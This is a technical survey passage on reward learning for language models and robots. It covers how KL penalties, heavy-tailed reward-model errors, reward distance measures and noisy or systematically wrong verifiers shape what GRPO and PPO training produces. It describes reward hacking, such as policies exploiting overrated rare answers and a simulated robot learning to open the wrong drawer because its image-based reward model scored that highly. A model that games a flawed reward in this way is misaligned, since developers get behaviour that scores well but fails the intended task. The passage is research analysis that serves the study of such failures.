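Training data may contain every relevant feature even though they can't contain every answer. Suppose the reward is a sum of one term for content and one for style. A reward model that has learned the scores of an ordinary refusal (1), an ordinary harmful answer (−1) and a refusal in emoji style (1) can correctly score a harmful answer in emoji style as −1, even if the training data included none. This fails if content and style interact in a way the sum can't express.

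Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, base a guarantee for language models on this kind of structure. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed, bounded features of the prompt and answer, and that training includes a KL penalty. The policy has the form that is optimal under this penalty for some choice of weights, so training can reach the best policy. Their main condition, feature coverage, concerns how the features vary between possible answers to the n training prompts. The features of any other prompt and answer must be a combination of these variations, apart from a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

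Under these conditions, the trained policy's reward minus penalty falls short of the maximum by an amount of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithms, so quadrupling the number of prompts halves the bound. The rate doesn't depend on the number of features, but it assumes that training has converged on the training prompts. Stopping gradient ascent after T steps adds a term of order T^(−1/4), which takes about n² steps to shrink to the size of the first term. With the noisier updates of stochastic gradient ascent, the added term is of order T^(−1/8) and the number of steps is about n⁴, or 10¹⁶ for 10,000 prompts. These are upper bounds, and practical training uses far fewer steps. Li and colleagues checked the rates in simulations with 24 and 32 features, not on a language model.

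The guarantee also assumes that training uses true rewards on its prompts, so it covers generalization to new prompts but not errors in the reward model. If a developer trains on a proxy that fits the assumptions, the guarantee implies that the policy will do well on new prompts according to the proxy. Tang and colleagues' bound is more relevant to the gap between the proxy and the true reward, because it applies to learned rewards, including those that aren't linear in any features.

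### Why a KL penalty doesn't remove the problem

Fluri and colleagues extend both of their results to penalised training. If the data cover every possible case, a small enough error still guarantees that training improves on the reference policy, unless that policy is already optimal for the true reward minus the penalty. But developers usually collect comparisons between the reference model's own answers. If they do, and every prompt has some bad answer that is sufficiently unlikely under that model, then for any mix of prompts, some reward model predicts the annotators' preferences almost perfectly on average, yet the policy that maximises its reward minus the penalty has high regret.

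The penalty grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. A policy that always gives an answer with reference probability p₀ incurs a penalty of β × ln(1/p₀). With β = 0.1, this is 1.15 when p₀ = 10⁻⁵ and 6.9 when p₀ = 10⁻³⁰. Scoring the answer 10 points too high outweighs either penalty, but in the second case it adds only 10⁻²⁹ to the average error. The rarer an answer is, the larger its error can be without noticeably raising the average on test data, and the penalty grows too slowly to compensate.

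### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the same weakness in *Catastrophic Goodhart* by asking how quickly large errors become rare. They write the proxy as the true reward plus an error and look at the error's distribution over the reference model's answers. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Otherwise it has a light tail, as the normal distribution does.

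If the proxy has a heavy tail, a policy can achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model. For example, it can give an answer that scores above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behave like the reference model. This adds roughly 10 or more to the average proxy reward for any large t. The table compares a heavy tail, where the reference model's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, with a light tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

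| t | Share of extreme answers | KL, heavy tail | χ², heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1,000,000 | 9.99 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence falls towards zero while the gain stays the same. The extreme answers are so few that they barely affect the true reward, unless it has a heavy tail too. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for an enormous proxy reward with no more true reward than before training. The heavy tail also makes the sum Z in the formula for the penalised optimum infinite for every β, so no optimal policy exists. With the light tail, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10.

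Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward of the penalised optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero if the error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β), then normalises. Because the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't change how the true reward is distributed. The policy therefore earns as much true reward as one trained on a perfect proxy with the same β, but it moves further from the reference model. For example, if the true reward and the error are normal with variances of 1 and 4, and β is 1, the true reward rises by 1 with either proxy, while the KL divergence is 0.5 with the perfect proxy and 2.5 with the flawed one.

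Independence is a strong assumption. It fails in the example of the overrated answer, where the only error is on an answer with the lowest true reward. All scores in that example are bounded, so no tail is heavy, yet the penalised optimum is still bad at β = 0.1. An error that averages zero at every level of true reward isn't enough either. Kwa and colleagues consider a normally distributed true reward and a proxy that is exact except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a larger variance. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from answers in that middle range. They give the limit of the average true reward as 0, but it is 1, because the highest scores come mostly from the top of that range. A perfect proxy would have raised the average without bound.

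### What measurements and later work found

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat were close to a normal distribution, as were the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail. Because sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, they also searched for sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

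Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. The results also don't explain why optimising against small reward models eventually lowers the true reward, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors and the true reward are dependent. The features that earn an answer an undeserved high score may also make it worse.

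Bounding the reward rules out heavy tails, but it can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Trading profits have heavy tails, and an agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, the true reward and the error follow a joint normal distribution. If a is the variance of the true reward, b that of the error and c their covariance, the average true reward among answers with a proxy score above a high threshold m is about

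m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

This is positive whenever the true reward varies more than the error. Since a + c is the covariance between the proxy and the true reward, a proxy that correlates positively with the true reward on ordinary answers remains useful at the extremes under the joint normal distribution. This doesn't hold for every distribution. The proxy in Kwa and colleagues' counterexample also has a positive correlation and a light tail, but it does not remain useful at the extremes.

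In the second case, the errors have a heavy tail and large errors mostly accompany low true rewards. Selecting for a high proxy score then drives the true reward to its minimum. This is worse than what Kwa and colleagues found for independent errors, where the true reward returns to its starting level. With one choice of parameters, the average true reward is 1 over all answers, about 0.14 among those with a proxy score above 10, and about 0.003 among those above 20. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier shown in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that a power-law error with a thicker tail than the true reward can make the proxy and the true reward negatively correlated among the highest-scoring answers.

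The χ² column in the table above suggests limiting the χ² divergence, because it grows as the extreme answers become rarer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a limit on the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits how far the proxy reward can rise. The Rényi family includes the KL divergence at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. Their theorem covers tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, which can be heavier than exponential but don't include power laws. For a power law with a finite variance, such as 1/t³, a limit on χ² still bounds the rise, as in the bound for correlated proxies. Best-of-n selection is also fairly safe under the theorem's assumptions, since the proxy reward grows at most as a power of log n.

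Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using a small reward model as the proxy and a stronger one in place of the true reward. Common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so the researchers created heavy tails by raising the scores to powers of up to 10 or by adding noise. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's score then no longer rose steadily with the proxy's. Higher-order penalties made the relationship steadier. The experiments show that the choice of penalty matters when the tails are heavy, but not that real reward models have such tails.

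### Distances that ignore harmless differences

The average error is also a flawed measure of quality because it counts differences that don't matter, such as a change of scale. It can also be small when the difference does matter, since two rewards can both be within 0.001 of zero everywhere and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Researchers have proposed three distances that remove harmless differences before comparing two rewards.

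Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a measure of the distance between two reward functions, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping from each reward by subtracting suitable averages. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two results and takes √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance, so scale and offset have no effect. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. In their experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would do, even in new environments.

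EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so its averages include moves that can't happen, such as a robot jumping across a room. A learned reward has no training data for such moves, so its scores for them can be meaningless. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues raised this objection in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) and proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses the transition probabilities to focus the comparison on realistic moves.

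Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that DARD can still depend on impossible moves. They describe a loop of three states and two rewards that differ only on moves that never occur. The rewards are equivalent in practice, but their DARD distance isn't zero. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) avoids this by also removing S′-redistribution, the harmless movement of reward between an action's possible outcomes. One version replaces the reward for each action with

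average of [R + γV(next state)] − V(state),

where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy. This is the action's advantage over that policy. The method then divides the result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two rewards.

| Distance | Differences it ignores | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping, positive scaling | Yes, but relative to the size of the rewards | No |
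| DARD | Shaping, positive scaling | None proved | Not in every environment |
| STARC | Shaping, positive scaling, S′-redistribution | Yes, relative to the range of policy values | Yes |

EPIC's bound is weaker because individual rewards can be large even when policies hardly differ in value. If the best policy is worth only 1 more than the worst, a guarantee that the regret is below 5 is useless. STARC's bound is a constant times the distance times the difference in value between the best and worst policies. It limits the loss from switching to any policy that the proxy ranks at least as high as the current one, not only to the proxy's optimal policy. The lower bound means that when the distance is large, following the proxy loses at least a certain share of that difference in value for some pair of policies. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.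 *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version that runs from 0 for the same ordering to 1 for the opposite one.

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC described above. Estimates in larger environments are noisier. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for the negated reward was 1.71. The estimates ranked the proxies correctly, but their absolute values were unreliable.

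All three distances require the true reward, so they are mainly useful for theory and for experiments where researchers know it. They also share the coverage problem. For a single prompt there is no shaping to remove, so EPIC reduces to the correlation formula. In the example of the overrated answer, weighting all four answers equally gives a distance of 0.64, close to the distance between unrelated rewards. Weighting each answer by its probability under the reference model, as sampling from that model does, gives a distance of 0.005.

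## Verifiers that make random mistakes

The reward model in the last section's example overrated the same rare answer every time, so training could exploit the error. A verifier can also make mistakes at random. For example, a test server that sometimes times out will reject some correct programs regardless of their content. Such mistakes can be very common without changing which policy is best.

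### False positives, false negatives and J

A verifier gives a reward of 1 when it accepts an answer and 0 when it rejects it. Its false positive rate is the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, and its false negative rate is the probability that it rejects a right one. The two rates combine into

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

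Suppose the mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right, and the verifier makes them afresh each time. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that

expected reward = false positive rate + J × true reward.

A verifier with a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30% has J = 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. Its expected reward is 0.2 for a wrong answer and 0.7 for a right one. The expected reward equals the true reward multiplied by J, plus the false positive rate, so any positive J preserves the ranking of all policies. If J is zero, all policies tie, and if J is negative, the policy that maximises the proxy always answers wrongly. If the error rates differ between prompts, always answering correctly remains optimal as long as J is positive on every prompt, but the ranking of imperfect policies may change.

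Learning works even when many of the rewards are mistakes. Suppose 4 of 16 sampled answers are right. On average, this verifier rewards 2.8 of the right answers and 2.4 of the 12 wrong ones, so 46% of the rewards go to wrong answers. The mean reward over all 16 answers is 0.325. Right answers average 0.375 above that mean, and wrong ones average 0.125 below it. With a perfect verifier, these differences would be twice as large, at 0.75 and 0.25.

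A verifier's overall accuracy is a poor indicator of its J. If 95% of a model's answers are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything is 95% accurate but has a J of 0. A verifier with a false positive rate of 60% and a false negative rate of 10% is only 42.5% accurate on the same answers, but its J is 0.3, so the model can learn from it.

### How GRPO changes the share of wrong answers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether random mistakes only slow training or also change where it ends. They use a mean-field analysis, which replaces the randomness of individual groups with averages and assumes very small steps. For a single prompt, let p be the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the noisy reward. In the simplest version, where one logit determines p, GRPO changes it at the rate

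−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

The factor J/σ is the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers, because their rewards differ by J on average and GRPO divides rewards by σ. The logit moves at a rate proportional to this gap times p(1 − p), because the model learns nothing from a group unless it contains both right and wrong answers. Converting the change in the logit to a change in p multiplies it by p(1 − p) again.

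Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls towards 0, a result Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". If J is negative, p rises towards 1, and if J is 0, p has no tendency to move either way. The one exception is a model that never gives a right answer, since training then has no right answers to reinforce.

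They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. This estimate is fairly accurate when half of the answers are wrong. When nearly all answers are wrong or nearly all are correct, the delay can be much longer or somewhat shorter, depending on which mistakes the verifier makes. Solving the equation for three verifiers with J = 0.5 gives the following numbers of steps, as multiples of the number with a perfect verifier.

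| Fall in the share of wrong answers | 20% false positives, 30% false negatives | 50% false negatives only | 50% false positives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 90% | 5.4 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| 90% to 10% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% to 1% | 6.1 | 6.6 | 1.4 |

The differences come from the division by σ, which amplifies the signal when nearly all rewards are the same. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the rewards become nearly identical late in training. False negatives keep σ large, so the signal fades as wrong answers become rare. After t steps, p is eventually proportional to 1/t² without false negatives and to 1/t with them. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, false positives likewise keep σ large and so weaken the signal.

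Rad and colleagues extend the equation to several right and several wrong answers. The direction still depends only on J, but learning is slower when the probability is spread over many answers. When J is positive, the right answer that was most likely at the start gradually displaces the other right answers, while the wrong answers become more equal in probability. A model trained this way can therefore lose variety even as its accuracy rises.

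### A test on code generation

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by using GRPO, with groups of 8 and no KL penalty, to train Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program's unit tests and then flipped the verdicts at random. The table gives the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

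| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up with the clean one. The collapse at J = −0.1 is also far larger than the equation predicts, since the initial drift should be about 15 times slower than in the clean run. Rad and colleagues suggest one reason. As the model gets worse, it may write more answers that exceed the length limit. These automatically get a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

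At J = 0.3, false positives lower accuracy by 1.4 points more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues relate this to the 1/t² and 1/t rates, but those rates predict the opposite, because the run with only false positives should finish faster. Learning speed at the start of training explains the result better. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.44 with false positives and 0.19 with false negatives, so the equation predicts learning 2.3 times as fast with false negatives. With groups of 8, the predicted ratio is only about 1.25, because 73% of the groups with false negatives contain no rewarded answer. For a model that is already right most of the time, the same reasoning predicts that false negatives would lower accuracy more.

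Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tried 25 combinations of the two error rates, but their design can't show which kind of error is worse. For each group of answers, they randomly decided whether to reject all the right ones and, separately, whether to accept all the wrong ones. If only one of these happens, every answer gets the same reward and GRPO makes no update. If both happen, all the advantages reverse. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probability of a missed update or of a reversal.

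### With a KL penalty, noise changes the destination

Under a KL penalty, multiplying the rewards by J has the same effect as dividing β by J. The optimal policy under the ordinary penalised objective multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by exp(J/β). If the reference model is right 5% of the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy is right 99.9% of the time with a perfect verifier, 88.7% with a J of 0.5 and only 28% with a J of 0.2. Lowering β closes this gap, but training for longer doesn't. With a J of 0.5, a β of 0.05 restores the original optimum.

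GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes these numbers but not the conclusion. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, under a KL penalty, random errors strictly lower GRPO's final success rate, though it is still above the reference model's when J is positive. Rad and colleagues' equation has the same property. The penalty makes the sudden change at J = 0 gradual. The final share of wrong answers is below the reference model's when J is positive, equal to it when J is zero, and above it when J is negative.

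### Experiments with flipped rewards

Several other experiments use simpler noise, which flips rewards between 0 and 1 with the same probability for right and wrong answers. Flipping 40% of rewards gives a J of 0.2, and flipping 50% gives a J of 0.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO and no KL penalty. For some of the questions, they flipped the rewards of all four sampled answers. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. With 50% flipped, training collapsed. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B also tolerated 40% but learned more slowly.

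Llama-3.1-8B did much worse, with its accuracy on MATH-500 falling to 0 at a flip rate of 30%, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning ability. Sampling noise, which the mean-field equation leaves out, may also contribute. If a model is right 5% of the time, 81% of its questions have no right answer among four samples. Flipping the rewards on 30% of questions then rewards four wrong answers on about 24 questions in every 100, while only about 13 have a right answer and unflipped rewards. Updates still favour right answers on average, but a run of bad ones could damage the model before it has learned much.

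Llama models may still tolerate noise in some settings, despite the collapse. In single runs by Plesner and colleagues on Python problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached peak scores between 0.643 and 0.678 at various flip rates, compared with 0.658 without flips. Its final scores were much lower than its peaks, both with and without flips.

Plesner and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen3 8B with GRPO, again without a KL penalty. They trained on 374 problems with three unit tests each and evaluated on 90 others. The table shows the average score late in training when they flipped all the test results in a group together. The score is the share of tests passed, with a deduction for answers that contain no code block.

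| Flip rate | J | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 |

With only three to six runs per setting, the true loss at a flip rate of 20% could plausibly be as large as 2.9 points. The deduction for a missing code block stayed accurate at every flip rate, so some of the improvement over the untrained model's score of 0.487 may come from learning the format rather than from the noisy correctness rewards.

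### Flipping a whole group or a single answer

Whether the flips affect a whole group or individual answers also matters. In tests by Plesner and colleagues, the best score of Qwen3 8B was 0.900 without flips and 0.891 with 10% whole-group flips. At the same rate, it was 0.864 with flips of individual answers and 0.854 with flips of individual test results. They saw a similar pattern with GLM4 9B. Each result for individual flips comes from only one or two runs.

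These cases have the same expected reward but different expected advantages. Flipping every reward in a group reverses every advantage in it, so with a flip rate of 10%, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times its clean value. In a group of 16 with one right answer, that answer has a clean advantage of 3.87, and whole-group flips reduce its average to 3.10. If each reward flips separately, the average falls to about 2.28, because even one false positive doubles the number of rewarded answers and lowers the right answer's advantage.

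Flipping each reward separately also creates updates where there should be none. If all 16 answers are wrong, flipping the whole group gives each of them a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero. With separate flips, at least one wrong answer is rewarded 81% of the time, and training reinforces it. These updates cancel on average, but they add noise.

Lv and colleagues expected the opposite. They flipped the rewards for all of a question's answers together because they thought separate flips would only slow convergence. The difference may come from the algorithm. PPO compares rewards with a separate network's prediction instead of the group's average, so if all the answers to a question are wrong and the flip gives them all a reward of 1, PPO can still reinforce them.

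### Short runs and clipping

When noise slows training, a fixed training budget can lower the final accuracy. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), El Mansouri and colleagues' noisy runs lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending mainly on the model. Those runs used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, so the losses don't contradict the mean-field result. The runs also left out clipping, which PPO and GRPO use to limit how far an update can change a token's probability. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy result by about 6 points.

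Clipping breaks the scaling by J. In Plesner and colleagues' runs, the clipping limits on changes in a token's probability were a fall of 20% and a rise of 28%. Suppose earlier updates on the same batch have already raised a token's probability by 50%. Clipping then removes the upward push if the token's answer has a positive advantage, but leaves the full downward push if a flip has made the advantage negative. On average, the probability therefore moves back towards the limit, even if flips are rare. Rad and colleagues show that clipping has almost no effect when steps are small enough to keep the probabilities within the limits.

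### Correcting for known error rates

If the two error rates are known, a trainer can subtract the false positive rate from each reward and divide by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates. With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%, an accepted answer gets (1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.6 and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.2)/0.5 = −0.4. The expected reward is then 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 for a right answer and 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0 for a wrong one, as with a perfect verifier.

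The correction multiplies both the signal and the noise by 1/J, so a J of 0.1 makes the noise ten times larger. GRPO's normalisation would cancel the correction, so the trainer has to apply it after normalising. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, the correction then works like a higher learning rate and, where there is a KL penalty, like a lower β. It can restore the intended balance between reward and penalty, but it doesn't identify the wrong verdicts.

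El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled data and reported gains of up to 6.7 percentage points on maths and 1.5 on code. Gupta and Joshi describe an alternative by Cai and colleagues that needs only the false negative rate. The method estimates this rate during training by sending about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects to a small second verifier. When false negatives depended on the answer's format, it scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward.

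Both methods assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give, so the verifier consistently rewarded particular mistakes. The second method then failed even when given the true error rates. In a blog post on this work, the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) explains that earlier evidence that training tolerates "100% incorrect" labels was misleading because many of those labels were correct. With labels that really were wrong, accuracy fell by more than 9%.

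### Why random rewards sometimes help

At J = 0 the rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they can't be corrected and shouldn't improve the model. However, in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

The result doesn't generalise well. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent maths competition. Rad and colleagues' code model gained only 0.6 points at J = 0, and Lv and colleagues' maths model collapsed. Random updates can also change a model substantially without favouring right answers. In Plesner and colleagues' four runs with 50% flips, the late scores had a mean of 0.355 and a standard deviation of 0.34.

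Shao and colleagues argue that clipping strengthens what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes reasoning in the form of code. This could happen because clipping restricts increases for rare tokens but not for common ones. Under an upper limit of 28% on relative increases, a token with a probability of 90% never reaches the limit, because it can rise by at most 11%. A token that rises from 10% to 15% has increased by 50%, which exceeds the limit, and further updates on the same batch pull it back on average. If the model's most common way of reasoning is also its most accurate, making it more common raises accuracy, even though the rewards are random.

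The size of this effect is in dispute. Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the clipping bias is too small to provide a useful signal. They also found gains on models outside the Qwen family, and attribute these gains to the strength of the model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) gives some support to this view. Rewards unrelated to correctness helped a Llama model on only two types of reasoning task, and the model rarely used code on those tasks, so a preference for code can't explain every case. But a strong model only makes improvement possible, and something must still steer training toward better answers.

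Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that neither model could have memorised, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Memorisation explains why the effect was so large on MATH-500 and mostly disappeared on newer problems, but not how random rewards would bring out memorised answers, so clipping may still play a part.

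Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, nearly as high as with correct rewards, then declined because the model kept reconsidering its answers until it reached its length limit. Unlike random rewards, this reward has a consistent direction, so the experiment doesn't solve the puzzle at J = 0. It does show that most of the improvement on this benchmark can come from bringing out abilities the model already has.

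None of these explanations has been ruled out, because they are compatible and the studies differ in their models, prompts and clipping settings. Contamination has the strongest direct evidence for MATH-500. It also weakens the evidence that Qwen models tolerate flipped rewards, because a high score on that benchmark may partly reflect recall. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing results against a run with random rewards and testing on problems published after the model's training data was collected.

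## Verifiers and reward models that misjudge particular answers

A model can learn to give a particular kind of wrong answer if the verifier always accepts it, whereas random acceptance of wrong answers gives the model no pattern to learn. Such a consistent error can ruin a training run or make no difference, depending mostly on how often the model already gives answers of that kind and on what else changes when it gives them more often.

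### How one score moves other answers

In the first section's toy model, every answer had its own logit, which changed at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. In a real model, answers share parameters. Shang and colleagues represent this by giving each answer y a list of features φ(y). The answer's logit is the sum of these features, each multiplied by an adjustable weight.

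A small change in the weights changes the logarithm of an answer's probability in proportion to φ(y) − φ̄, where φ̄ is the average of the features over the policy's answers. The gradient of the average proxy reward is therefore

Σ p(z) × r(z) × [φ(z) − φ̄] = Σ p(z) × A(z) × φ(z),

where the sums run over all answers z, and the advantage A(z) is r(z) minus the average reward. The two sides are equal because Σ p(z) r(z) φ̄ is the average reward times Σ p(z) φ(z). Training moves the weights in this direction, so the logit of y changes at the rate

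p(y) × A(y) × |φ(y)|² + Σ p(z) × A(z) × φ(z)·φ(y),

where the second sum runs over all answers other than y.

The first term is the answer's own push. The second adds the pushes on other answers, weighted by how similar they are to y. In the three-answer example, the own pushes are 0.05 for the best answer, 0.4 for the mediocre one and −0.45 for the bad one. Suppose all feature lists have length 1, the best and bad answers have a similarity of 0.2, and the mediocre answer has a similarity of 0 to both. The logit of the best answer changes at a rate of 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.45 = −0.04. The best answer becomes less likely at first because it resembles a common bad answer, even though its score is correct and the highest of the three.

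The equation assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and fixed features. In a language model, the features also change, so the equation is only a guide to the direction of training.

### Wrong scores that do little harm

A wrong score is usually benign if it is below the proxy's average at the start of training. Suppose the proxy gives the bad answer −0.3 instead of −1. The starting average is then 0.315, and the bad answer's own push is −0.28 instead of −0.45. Exact policy gradient training never lowers the average proxy reward, so this push stays negative throughout. The error may change how fast the answer loses probability, but the answer won't gain probability unless it closely resembles others with high scores.

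The exception is the truly best answer. If the proxy scores it at −1, training makes it less likely from the start, and the model ends up always giving the mediocre answer, for a loss of 0.2. Nothing is lost in the long run if another equally good answer has the right score.

A wrong score also does little harm on an answer that the model almost never gives, because the answer's probability multiplies its push. Shang and colleagues make this precise in their Proposition 2. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the proxy is wrong only about a set of answers Z, by at most Δ. If the starting probability of Z is at most

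2ε / (Δ × exp(10B²T)),

then up to time T, the policy trained on the proxy and the one trained on the true reward never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any set of answers. B is the length of the longest feature list, and T is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps.

The exponential comes from two sources. First, advantages are at most 2, so no logit can change faster than 2B², and the probability of Z can grow by a factor of at most exp(4B²T). Second, the two gradients are nearly the same while Z is rare, but any small difference between the two sets of weights can grow by a factor of exp(6B²T).

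The required probability therefore shrinks exponentially with training time. With B = 1, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.01, it is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for T = 1 and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for T = 2. Useful training takes longer. For example, with one right and one wrong answer that share no features, raising the success rate from 5% to 95% takes about 25 units of time, and the required probability is then about 10⁻¹¹¹. A single answer of several hundred tokens can be that rare, but a whole class of answers, such as everything written in an unusual style, is unlikely to be.

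The proposition covers the worst case, but a rare answer often stays harmless for much longer. Suppose a policy has otherwise settled on the best answer, and an unrelated answer has a probability of 1 in 100,000 but scores one point higher. The unrelated answer takes about 50,000 units of time to reach a probability of one half, because only its own tiny push can raise it. If it shares features with answers that training is reinforcing, their pushes raise it too, however rare it is, and its growth can be exponential.

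### Bad answers with high scores

The familiar harmful error is a bad answer with a higher score than the best one. If the proxy gives the bad answer 1.5, the starting average is 1.125. Even the best answer, with its correct score of 1, is then below average. Training pushes down both acceptable answers from the first step and ends with a true reward of −1. (A bad answer scored above the average but below the best one can also cause harm, by making training stall.)

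The harm can be hard to notice when training improves the policy in other ways. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Most other attempts achieved little and had low scores. After training, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the researchers instead rewarded the robot for actually completing the task, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

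Robometer scored opening the wrong drawer about as highly as opening the right one. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, compared with 85% for failures of any kind, most of which were easy to recognise. The policies made a similar error on a real robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% of trials before training to 24% after it.

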